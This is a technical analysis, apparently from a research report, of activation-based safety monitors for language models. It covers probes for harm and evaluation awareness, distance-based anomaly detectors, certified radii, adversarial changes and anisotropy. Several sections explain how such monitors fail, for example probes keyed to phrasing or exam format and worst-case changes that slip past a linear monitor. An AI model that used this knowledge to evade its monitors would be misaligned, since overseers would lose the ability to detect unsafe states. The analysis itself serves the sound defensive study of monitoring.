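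A text-only classifier is a useful baseline for a probe. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes, which classified prompts by their counts of words and short phrases. Its accuracy on the original datasets ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was mostly above 95 percent. The probes didn't necessarily rely on words, but high accuracy on this benchmark can't show whether a probe detects harm or only vocabulary. Gao points out that activation vectors can't add information to the full input, just as SAE entries can't add any to the activation vectors. Gao therefore requires a probe to beat a good text classifier before anyone credits the activations with extra predictive value.

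Wang and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because their harmful and harmless training prompts came from different datasets and differed in phrasing as well as harm. Devbunova (2026) found in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that changing the training data can make a large difference for probes meant to detect whether a model is processing a test or a real user's request.

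Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in format. Devbunova took 1,076 prompts of each kind, matched for length, and added two more groups: opening lines from a dialogue test, and chat requests rewritten as exam questions. Devbunova trained one probe on only the benchmark questions and original chat messages, and another on all four groups. Activation vectors in the model, Llama-3.1-8B, have 4,096 dimensions, which is more than the number of prompts used to train the first probe, so that probe could have fitted any labelling of them. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as a test.

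| Prompts | Correct answer | Original contrast | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Chat requests | Real use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chat requests rewritten as exam questions | Real use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned to detect the exam format. Rewriting chat requests in a formal tone, without that format, barely changed its output.

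The second probe does not rely on exam format alone, but it may not track a general concept of being tested. Its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise each group separately. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as real use, although researchers wrote those prompts for testing.

Researchers can also train a probe on matched pairs of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs in which both prompts share a task, style, length and topic, and differ only in whether their wording suggests a test or real use. Matching removes many alternative explanations for the probe's accuracy, though the probe might still respond to a word such as "benchmark".

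### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Testing a probe on held-out data can reveal that it has learned the wrong feature only if the held-out examples separate that feature from the right one. Suppose phrasing matches harm in 99 percent of prompts, in both the training and test data. A probe that detects only phrasing is then 99 percent accurate on held-out prompts. If an attacker or a new group of users makes phrasing unrelated to harm, the probe's accuracy falls to 50 percent.

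Suppose phrasing matches harm in all but about ten of 1,000 test prompts. Only those ten show which property the probe tracks, and they barely affect its overall accuracy. If phrasing matches harm in every prompt, no test set from the same source, however large, can separate the two. An operator should therefore report accuracy separately for prompts where harm is present without a feature suspected of accompanying it, or the reverse. This only works for properties that someone has thought of, and harm and ten other yes-or-no properties already have 2,048 possible combinations.

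A probe that recognises only the phrasing of known attacks is still a useful monitor for as long as attackers keep using that phrasing. But its accuracy is poor evidence that the model represents harm, and it can't show whether the model uses the probe's direction.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes from its benchmark results that language models hold safety information "in linearly separable form". Its probes scored 99, 83 and 84 percent on three benchmarks, measured by F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught. But the probes had 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on a single activation vector from the same model has 4,097. The scores show that a classifier can predict these benchmarks' labels from the model's activations, but not that the classes are linearly separable or that harm is the property that separates them.

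## Concentration of measure: distances and small perturbations

Anomaly detectors flag activation vectors that lie far from normal ones, but in thousands of dimensions distances vary much less than in a plane. The cause is concentration of measure, the tendency of smooth functions of many weakly dependent coordinates to stay close to their typical value.

A function f has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance r changes its output by at most K·r. Let z be a vector of d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The standard concentration inequality is then

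P(|f(z) − E f(z)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2K²))

where E f(z) is the average value of f. The bound doesn't contain d. The average may grow with the number of dimensions, but the fluctuations around it stay within a few multiples of K. The length of z, its distance from any fixed point and its score on a probe of length 1 all have K = 1.

### Points in a thin shell

The squared length of z is the sum of its d squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 4,096, the mean is 4,096 and the standard deviation is 90.5. The length is therefore close to √d = 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly every point lies at a distance between 61 and 67 from the mean.

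A Gaussian distribution is densest at its mean, but the region around the mean contains almost no points because it has so little volume. In 4,096 dimensions, a ball of radius 32 has only 1/2⁴⁰⁹⁶ of the volume of a ball of radius 64.

Each coordinate of the difference between two independent points has variance 2, so the squared distance between them averages 2d. *CFOF* (Angiulli, 2019) gives the averages for coordinates of any variance σ², which are dσ² for the squared distance from the mean and 2dσ² for the squared distance between two points. With d = 4,096 and σ = 1, two random points are about 90.5 apart, with a standard deviation of 1. Among a million other points, the nearest to a given point is about 86 away and the farthest about 95.

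The effect is already visible in far fewer dimensions. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports that 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional unit cube have an average pairwise distance of 2.87 and a median nearest-neighbour distance of 1.97.

### When the nearest neighbour is barely nearer

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a more general result that doesn't require Gaussian or independent coordinates. Let D be the distance from a query point to a random data point, and let p be any fixed positive number. If

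Var(Dᵖ)/(E[Dᵖ])² → 0 as d grows,

then for every c > 0, the probability that the farthest data point is at most 1 + c times as far away as the nearest one approaches 1. The theorem assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, that the query is independent of them, and that their number stays fixed as d grows. The proof is short. The condition forces Dᵖ divided by its average towards 1 for each data point, so the smallest and largest of a fixed number of such ratios also approach 1.

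The result depends on the variance condition, which holds for independent, identically distributed coordinates and for some data whose coordinates are all correlated. It fails if all the coordinates of each point are equal, because the points then lie on a line.

Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points to see how fast the contrast between the nearest and farthest distances disappears as dimension increases. With uniform random coordinates, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. When they placed points on a two-dimensional plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, the contrast stayed about as high as for ordinary two-dimensional data.

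Some data approach the theorem's limit slowly. One of the paper's examples has independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These data meet the theorem's condition, but at d = 4,096 the standard deviation of the squared distance is still about 20 percent of its average, compared with 2 percent when the variances are equal.

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, proved the converse, that the relative variance must go to zero if the farthest and nearest distances become equal. Their proof assumes a sample large enough for the average of Dᵖ to lie between its smallest and largest values. They also showed that when each coordinate is a weighted sum of shared factors plus independent noise, Euclidean distances generally keep their contrast if at least one factor contributes to a number of coordinates that grows in proportion to d. For a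 single factor, uniform between 0 and 2 and equally weighted in every coordinate, their formula gives a relative variance of the squared length that approaches 0.8 without noise and 0.26 with noise of variance 1 as d grows.

Having many factors doesn't by itself make distances concentrate. In their analysis, distances did concentrate when a growing number of independent, zero-mean factors also had perpendicular directions. Superposition can come close to that case. Suppose a layer adds up rare, independent features of value 1 along nearly perpendicular directions, with k active on average. The squared length of the activation vector is then roughly the number of active features, which has mean k and standard deviation √k. The relative spread is therefore 1/√k, or 10 percent for k = 100, whether the layer has 4,096 or 12,288 dimensions.

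### Hubs

High-dimensional data can also contain hubs, points that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 Gaussian points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. They measured the skewness of these counts, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. The skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

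Hubs, the points that appear in many other points' nearest-neighbour lists, form near the mean. The average squared distance from a fixed point q to a random standard Gaussian point in d dimensions is ‖q‖² + d, so a point slightly closer to the mean than usual is also slightly closer, on average, to the other points. Because all distances are nearly equal, this small difference is enough to put it in many more lists. If we list the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 such points in 4,096 dimensions, a normal approximation predicts that a point at the typical distance of 64 from the mean appears in about one list, while a point at 62.6 appears in about 90.

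Radovanović and colleagues also examined 50 real data sets. They shuffled the values within each coordinate, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the dependence between coordinates. Hubness rose in the vast majority of the high-dimensional sets. In one set with 216 coordinates but an estimated intrinsic dimension of 8.5, the skewness rose from 0.8 to 5.5. Hubness therefore depends more on the number of directions in which the data actually vary than on the number of coordinates.

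In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in five language models. Comparing the models' internal vectors by Euclidean distance generally produced hubs with no useful meaning, although distances did not concentrate in every case. The models' next-token predictions also had hubs, but these were common tokens such as "the" and were often good guesses. On one set of texts, Pythia's top prediction was correct 39 percent of the time when it was a hub and 28 percent of the time when it was not.

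In a monitor that classifies an input by its nearest stored examples, a single hub could decide the result for many unrelated inputs. An operator can look for hubs by counting how often each stored example appears among the nearest neighbours of harmless inputs.

### A distance detector and a probe on the same shift

Suppose ordinary activation vectors have 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and a dangerous state shifts the vector by 5 standard deviations along one direction. The shift raises the average squared distance from the mean by 5² = 25. But the squared distance of ordinary vectors has a standard deviation of 90.5, so the increase is only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

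A detector based on squared distance needs a threshold of about 4,309 to flag only 1 percent of normal vectors. At that threshold, it catches about 2 percent of dangerous vectors. Its AUROC is about 0.58. A linear probe along the direction of the shift gives normal vectors a mean score of 0 and dangerous vectors a mean score of 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 on the probe's score also flags 1 percent of normal vectors, but it catches 99.6 percent of dangerous ones.

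The table gives the percentage of dangerous cases that each detector catches at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Distance from the mean | Probe along the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 75 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 11 | over 99.9 |
| 15 | 55 | over 99.9 |
| 20 | 97 | over 99.9 |

A shift of length δ raises the squared distance by δ², while the standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2d). The shift therefore has to grow like the fourth root of d to remain equally detectable by distance. The probe's performance depends only on δ, because noise in the other 4,095 directions doesn't affect its output.

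The probe's advantage comes entirely from knowing the direction. The shift along a random direction is typically only 5/64, or about 0.08, so a probe along that direction would catch about 1.2 percent of cases, fewer than the distance detector. No detector that treats all directions alike can do better than the distance detector in this example, because it can use only the vector's length. Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by the data's spread, would give the same result because the spread here is the same in every direction.

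Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) write in *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* that concentration gives anomaly scores short tails, which makes normal and abnormal cases harder to separate. Angiulli proved that classical outlier scores based on distance or density concentrate, and designed an alternative that doesn't. The alternative scores a point by how far down other points' nearest-neighbour lists one must go before the point appears in a set fraction of those lists.

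But spreading the scores out isn't enough to separate the two groups. According to Angiulli's formula for very high dimensions, the only property of the point that affects the new score is its standardised squared distance from the mean. In the example above, the new score would rank the vectors in the same order as plain distance, and a threshold with 1 percent false positives would still catch about 2 percent of the dangerous cases.

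### When distances stay informative

Distance is good at detecting a difference spread over many coordinates. Suppose the dangerous state shifts every coordinate by half a standard deviation. The squared distance from the mean rises by 4,096 × 0.25 = 1,024, which is 11 times its normal spread, so the distance detector catches nearly every case. For a fixed shift per coordinate, this rise is proportional to d while the spread is proportional to √d, so additional dimensions make detection easier.

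The distances in this case still look concentrated. Two normal vectors are typically 90.5 apart, and a normal and a dangerous one 96. The difference is only 6 percent, but distances within each group vary by about 1, so a vector's nearest neighbours almost always come from its own group. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues more generally that distances are meaningful if they carry information about the underlying truth, and that concentration doesn't determine whether they do. It found that neighbour relations can remain correct even when noise accounts for most of the distance.

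Beyer and colleagues identified a related exception, in which the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one. The points in that cluster are then clearly nearer to the query than the rest. Their ranking within the cluster may mean little, but a classifier only needs to identify the cluster. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate on high-dimensional data, whereas full concentration would make their predictions random.

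Averaging several vectors can also help. If 20 independent vectors all have the same 5-standard-deviation shift, averaging them preserves the shift but reduces the noise. A distance detector applied to the average catches more than 99 percent of such groups at the same false-positive rate. A monitor would gain less from averaging tokens from one text, because they aren't independent.

The last exception is data with low intrinsic dimension. Suppose normal vectors vary in only ten of the 4,096 directions, and the dangerous shift of 5 lies along one of the ten. The squared distance from the mean then averages 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The shift adds 25 on average, which is more than five standard deviations. At 1 percent false positives, the distance detector catches more than 85 percent of dangerous cases.

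### How many directions activation vectors vary in

Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. If data vary in D directions near a point, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows like rᴰ. Let μ be the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. When the data have even density locally, the natural logarithm of μ averages 1/D. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting estimate for n points:

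D ≈ n/(log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ)

An average logarithm of 0.1 implies ten dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions the average would be 0.00024, so the second neighbour would be only about 0.02 percent farther away than the first.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied a version of this method to five language models with d = 4,096, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They took the last token's activation vector from each passage in samples of 10,000 short passages, and compared distances to more remote neighbours to reduce the effect of noise. The estimates were of the order of ten in all five models and peaked in intermediate layers, where they were lower for text with shuffled words. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* also found a middle-layer peak in six models.

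Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend heavily on the sample. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B's representations of texts ending in nouns and texts ending in prepositions. Nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in samples with natural vocabulary, but prepositions did when each sample contained 25 different words with 400 examples of each.

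Their explanation is that vectors for the same word cluster together. With 400 examples per word, an estimate based on the nearest 128 neighbours measures how one word's vectors vary with context. With 20 examples per word, most of those neighbours must be vectors for other words, so the estimate measures how vectors vary across the vocabulary. As the sample composition and neighbourhood size changed, the estimates switched from measuring one type of variation to the other where this explanation predicts.

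*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte, 2026) goes further and argues, from theory and experiments, that common estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension of neural representations. A figure of "about ten" is therefore best read as describing neighbour distances at one scale. It's still strong evidence that activation vectors don't behave like 4,096 independent coordinates, because neighbour distances would then be nearly equal.

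Some distances can be uninformative even when the data has low intrinsic dimension. For example, data can vary in only ten directions locally and still lie on a curved surface where every point is equally far from the mean. A detector based on distance from the mean could then fail even though one based on nearby examples works.

Neighbours can also be close for reasons unrelated to danger. In the early and middle layers that Osman and colleagues examined, almost all of a vector's nearest neighbours ended in the same word, provided the sample contained enough examples of it. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples, still far above chance. Distance therefore carries information in these models, but a monitor that compares last-token vectors might match a harmful request to harmless ones that end in the same word.

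### Does concentration "invalidate" distance?

Levin (2026), in *Epistemology of Generative AI*, argues that concentration "invalidates" distance-based reasoning as a way of gaining knowledge. On this view, all points in a high-dimensional space are about equally far apart, so meaning must lie in direction, and cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) must replace distance.

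The law of cosines, which Levin uses to support this argument, contradicts it. If two vectors both have length √d, their squared distance is

‖x − y‖² = 2d·(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them. A larger cosine always means a smaller distance, so the two measures rank every pair identically. With d = 4,096, perpendicular vectors are 90.5 apart and vectors with a cosine of 0.1 are 85.9 apart. Levin is right that a cosine of 0.1 is a strong signal against a background where random cosines are typically 0.016. But the difference of 4.6 in distance is just as strong a signal, since random distances between vectors of this length vary by only about 0.7. The two measures can disagree only when lengths differ, and in that case the lengths have not fully concentrated.

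The general claim also omits the theorems' conditions. Levin acknowledges that the results are asymptotic and assume independent Gaussian components, but says real embeddings show the same tendencies. Neighbour distances measured in language models suggest that they don't. Beyer and colleagues themselves warned against concluding that nearest neighbours are never meaningful in high dimensions.

When normal data vary about equally in thousands of directions, an unweighted distance misses a moderate shift along one of them, even if a probe along that direction would detect that shift almost every time.

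### Random and worst-case changes

A monitor's guarantee may also have to cover small changes to the activation vector. In d dimensions, a change of length r moves the score of a length-1 probe by up to r in the worst direction, but typically by only r/√d in a random direction. At d = 4,096, the worst-case shift is 64 times the typical one.

The certified radius of a decision is a distance R for which someone has proved that no change shorter than R can reverse the decision. For a linear monitor with threshold τ, the largest such radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary:

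R = |s(x) − τ|/‖w‖

In the example above, a dangerous vector with the average score of 5 lies 2.67 above the threshold, so its certified radius is 2.67. That is about 4 percent of the vector's typical length of 64. A random change would need a length of about 171 to typically move the score that far.

Because of this gap, random testing can't reveal the worst case. If an operator adds random changes of length 10 to the same vector, each has less than a 1 in 10⁶⁰ chance of taking the score below the threshold. No feasible number of trials would find a failure, although a change of length 2.68 in the right direction would cause one.

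Certified radii also show how a monitor's true-positive rate falls as the permitted change grows. The probe in the example catches 99.6 percent of unmodified dangerous vectors. It is certain to catch 95 percent of dangerous vectors after any change shorter than 1, 75 percent after any change shorter than 2, and 37 percent after any change shorter than 3.

A nonlinear monitor has a certified radius of at least |s(x) − τ|/K, where K is its score's Lipschitz constant. The same K limits both the score's random fluctuations in the concentration inequality and its worst-case changes. Distance from a fixed point has K = 1, so a distance detector is also easy to certify. A small neural network may have a large K, or a K that is hard to bound tightly.

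A monitor's decision can be wrong even when its certified radius is large, as when a dangerous vector scores far below the threshold. The radius also applies to changes in the activation vector rather than the prompt, and changing one word of the prompt may move that vector a long way. A guarantee for text would need a bound on how far each permitted edit can move the vector.

### Concentration theorems on adversarial examples

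An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have used several theorems based on concentration of measure to argue that high-dimensional classifiers can't avoid adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reviews these theorems and tests one of their main assumptions.

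Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier when the data lie on concentric high-dimensional spheres. Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019) proved a broader result for any classifier that makes some errors, provided the data distribution concentrates strongly enough, as the uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube does.

The argument is easiest to follow for Gaussian data. Suppose a classifier errs on a region that contains a share p of all inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard result, says that the share of inputs within a distance r of that region is at least

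Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. With an error rate of 1 percent, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99 percent lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on d, whereas the typical length of an input grows like √d. At d = 4,096, a change of 4.65 is about 7 percent of the input's length.

The inequality becomes an equality when the error region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For Gaussian data, no other error region of the same probability is farther from inputs on average, so a more complex classifier with the same error rate can't exceed this average distance by curving its boundary.

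For real data, the weak point is the assumption that probability spreads smoothly through the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues about images, which they treat as points in a cube with sides of length 1. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, the share of that class's images that it either misclassifies or could misclassify after a change of length at most r is at least

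1 − U·exp(−πr²)/(2πr)

where U is the highest probability density of the class. For a class spread evenly over the cube, U = 1 and the bound at r = 1 is 99.3 percent. If the class occupies a tiny part of the cube, U is enormous and the bound may fall below zero, where it says nothing.

The researchers estimated the volumes of image classes in three data sets to see which case applies. For each class, they generated at least 30,000 altered copies of its images, for example by rotating or cropping them, and measured the smallest box around the copies with sides along the principal directions of variation. For colour photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 dimensions), the average class had a volume of about e⁻²⁴⁵⁸. At that volume, the theorem gives no information until r is about 28, more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube. The volume per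 dimension shrank further at higher resolutions.

These volumes are rough estimates, because the altered copies are not a fair sample of all possible images and some real images may fall outside the boxes. Still, the volumes would have to be many orders of magnitude larger for the theorem to apply to changes as small as the ones that interest researchers.

Robust classifiers may not exist for these images even though the bound fails. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite work by Pal and colleagues showing that a robust classifier is possible only if at least one class occupies an exponentially small volume and the classes are sufficiently far apart. The second condition is generally impractical to check for real images.

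The volume measurements concern pixels, so they don't show whether activation vectors meet the theorems' assumptions. The low estimates of intrinsic dimension suggest that activation vectors also occupy a small part of their space. If so, the theorems may not show that most inputs lie close to a monitor's errors. The formula for a linear monitor's certified radius holds for any distribution of inputs, and an operator can calculate the radius for every labelled case from the score, the threshold and the length of w.

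## Anisotropy and the meaning of cosine similarity

The calculations for random directions assumed that vectors spread evenly around the origin. Activation vectors are usually anisotropic, meaning they spread unevenly, and this can happen in three ways. The vectors can have a large component in common, called a shared offset, which places the whole cloud of points far from the origin. They can vary much more along a few dominant directions than along the rest. They can also have extreme coordinates, which are individual entries among the d numbers that are far larger than the others.

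An extreme coordinate is an offset or a dominant direction that lies along one axis, so rotating the axes would hide it without changing any distance or angle. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, found examples in the speech model XLSR-53. In one late layer, the largest coordinate averaged about 27,000, the next about 7,900, and the median about −460.

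### A filter that flags everything

Let μ be the average activation vector, and write each vector as x = μ + r, where r is the remainder. Suppose μ holds a share s of every vector's squared length, and the remainders are perpendicular to μ. The cosine similarity of two vectors is then

cos(x, y) = s + (1 − s)·c

where c is the cosine between their remainders. For unrelated inputs c is close to 0, so with s = 0.95 their cosine similarity is about 0.95. A safety filter that blocks anything with a cosine of at least 0.9 to a stored attack would block every input. Even two vectors with exactly opposite remainders have a cosine of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

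Subtracting μ from every vector (centring) leaves only c. In this idealised case, the operator could instead keep the raw vectors and raise the threshold. A raw cosine of 0.99 corresponds to c = 0.8, so filters with those thresholds would block the same inputs.

Centring can change the ranking if the remainders differ in length. Suppose μ has squared length 0.95 and a query's remainder has squared length 0.05. A related vector with an equally long remainder and c = 0.4 has a raw cosine of 0.970 with the query. An unrelated vector whose remainder has squared length 0.005 has a raw cosine of 0.972, because it lies closer to the direction all the vectors share. The unrelated vector therefore ranks first by raw cosine. After centring, the related vector ranks first, with a cosine of 0.4 compared with 0 for the unrelated one.

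### Measures that disagree

The most common measure of anisotropy is the mean cosine similarity between random pairs of vectors. The related mean-norm ratio is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. If all vectors have the same length, the mean cosine is the square of this ratio. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports both measures for three models. In CodeLlama, the lowest mean cosine in any layer was 0.74 and the lowest ratio was 0.85, whose square is 0.72.

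Both of these measure the offset. Two others measure how evenly the variance is spread around the mean. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the data's principal directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

Effective rank is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), where p_i is the i-th variance's share of the total. It equals d, the number of dimensions, when all the variances are equal, and 1 when a single direction has all the variance.

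The two measures can differ greatly between those extremes. Suppose one of 4,096 directions has variance 1,000 and the rest have variance 1. The participation ratio is 5,095²/1,004,095, or about 26, while the effective rank is about 1,310. A third common measure is the number of directions needed to cover 98 percent of the variance, which here is 3,995. The participation ratio is low because squaring gives the one large variance most of the weight, although that direction holds only 20 percent of the total variance.

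If these vectors have no offset, their mean cosine is 0, as it is for evenly spread vectors, but individual cosines vary much more. For Gaussian data, the root-mean-square cosine is about 0.16, ten times the value for evenly spread vectors, because two vectors often both have large components along the dominant direction, with the same or opposite signs.

Real models show the same disagreement. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. However, it took 3,477 directions to cover 98 percent of the variance in OPT and only two in Qwen. Centring would remove most of OPT's anisotropy but leave Qwen's dominant directions in place.

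The length of the average vector is a misleading measure of anisotropy unless it is divided by the vectors' typical length. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) examined the input token vectors of six open models and concluded that GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as most of the others, because its average vector had length 21.99. Its mean cosine was 0.05, whereas SmolLM2-135M had an average vector of length 2.18 and a mean cosine of 0.45. Multiplying every vector by ten makes the average ten times longer without changing the angles between vectors, so the large figure for GPT-OSS mostly reflects the scale of its vectors.

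### Measurements in current models

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found anisotropy in every layer of three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Newer and larger models have it too. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) averaged each question's token vectors and measured the mean cosine between unrelated questions in ten open models. The means ranged from 0.79 to 0.98, and in five models the average unrelated pair would exceed a threshold of 0.9.

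To compare models, the paper subtracts each model's baseline b from the raw cosine and divides the result by 1 − b, which reverses the offset formula above. The table applies this correction to a raw cosine of 0.98.

| Model | Mean cosine of unrelated questions | Raw cosine of 0.98 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91 | 0.77 |
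| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.98 | 0.04 |

A raw cosine of 0.98 is strong evidence of similarity in Aya but almost no evidence of it in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a cosine threshold chosen for one model can't be reused for another.

The figures also depend on which vectors researchers compare. Schulte found a mean cosine of about 0.2 between the final vectors of different prompts in a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in Pythia. Averaging over tokens could explain much of the gap between the two Llama results, because it cancels part of what differs between tokens and keeps the offset. If the offset accounts for 20 percent of each token vector's squared length and the remainders are independent, it accounts for 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8/20), or 83 percent, of the squared length of an average of 20 tokens.

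Even a cosine similarity of 0.2 is far above the typical magnitude of 0.016 for random directions at d = 4,096. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports that in transformers for several kinds of data, the average cosine similarity between representations is so high that evenly spread vectors would rarely reach it.

The most extreme figure comes from Mamba-130M, a small language model that updates a fixed-size internal state as it reads text. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) measured a mean cosine of 0.9999 between its raw states for different sentences, an angle of less than one degree. They trained a small neural probe on the final states to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and it put all 1,043 validation sentences in the more common class.

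Wagh and Singh attribute this failure to anisotropy, arguing that a probe can't learn a boundary when its input barely changes. But the same kind of state gave 79 percent accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, where guessing gives about 50 percent. On a set of sentence pairs, the model's averaged outputs had a mean cosine of 0.9966 and one type of vector from the language model RoBERTa had a mean cosine of 0.9985, yet probes on both learned something about grammar. A high mean cosine alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. Centring the states and enlarging the differences between them before training would help show whether the grammatical information was missing or just small.

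### Why it arises

One explanation for anisotropy is word frequency. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which training updates for rare tokens push all the token vectors in a common direction. They also tracked token vectors during training and found that frequent tokens in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In two EuroBERT models, whose training data gave languages more equal weight, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1.

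A related explanation is that training a model to raise the probability of the correct next token, while using one matrix for both input and output tokens, can squeeze the token vectors into a narrow cone. Neither account can be complete, because *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) found anisotropy in language models that build words from characters and in transformers trained on data other than text.

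That paper also found anisotropy in untrained transformer layers and suggested that it may come from self-attention, which transformers use to combine information across tokens. The test on untrained layers didn't measure how training changes the effect. Attention can't be the only cause, since Mamba has no attention and its states were the most anisotropic of all.

Syntax might also contribute to anisotropy. Grammatical structure takes up prominent directions in some models, and Bernas and colleagues argue that this structure favours a low-dimensional arrangement. They propose that training then reinforces the directions along which activation vectors already vary. In ten models, they identified the main directions of variation early in training and compared the gradients along these directions with those along others. Early gradients often had at least ten times as much energy per dimension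 along the main directions, and the difference was usually smaller late in training.

This comparison partly guarantees its own result because the gradient for a linear layer's weights is an error multiplied by the layer's input, as in training a probe. Gradients therefore tend to be large wherever the inputs vary most. The experiment shows that reinforcement is possible, but not what initially made those directions dominant. Holmström and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by training models with a modified Adam optimiser that suppresses anisotropy.

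### Defect or useful compression?

Anisotropy doesn't seem to make models worse, although researchers first treated it as a defect because it makes unrelated inputs look alike. Holmström and colleagues trained 21 models on English tasks and tested them in other languages. The two families that did best, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic. Holmström and colleagues also cite work in which making vectors less evenly spread during fine-tuning improved performance.

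A layer that separates classes well will unavoidably have some unevenness in variance across directions. If two equally common groups each have variance 1 and their means lie 10 apart along one direction, the total variance along that direction is 26. Giving the original vectors equal variance in every direction would mean giving up that separation or adding equally large variance in every other direction.

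Bernas and colleagues mention a stronger claim, that concentrating variation in a few directions acts as dimensionality reduction and helps models generalise. The evidence is indirect. Model families also differ in training data and size, so we can't conclude that anisotropy caused the success of Qwen3 and SmolLM3.

The location of the relevant information matters more for a monitor. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to recognise which of ten languages a text was in. At many middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3-3B and BLOOM-7.1B, probes restricted to the directions that account for 98 percent of the variance did no better than chance, while probes on the remaining directions were 96 to 99 percent accurate. A monitor that kept only the dominant directions to save computation would have discarded the information about language.

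### What it does to each detector

Suppose we replace every activation vector x with Dx, where D is an invertible matrix that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Any linear probe with weights w can keep the same scores by using (D⁻¹)ᵀw instead, because ⟨(D⁻¹)ᵀw, Dx⟩ = ⟨w, x⟩. An unregularised probe with a unique best fit therefore gives the same scores after retraining. Adding a fixed vector to every activation changes every score by the same constant, which the probe's bias b can cancel.

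This invariance fails if the probe can separate its training examples perfectly, as it nearly always can with fewer examples than dimensions. Scaling up the weights of a probe that separates the examples then always reduces the training loss, so there is no best fit, and the direction that gradient descent approaches depends on how the vectors are scaled. A regularised probe also depends on the scaling, because stretching the vectors along a direction reduces the weight the probe needs there, and therefore the regularisation penalty.

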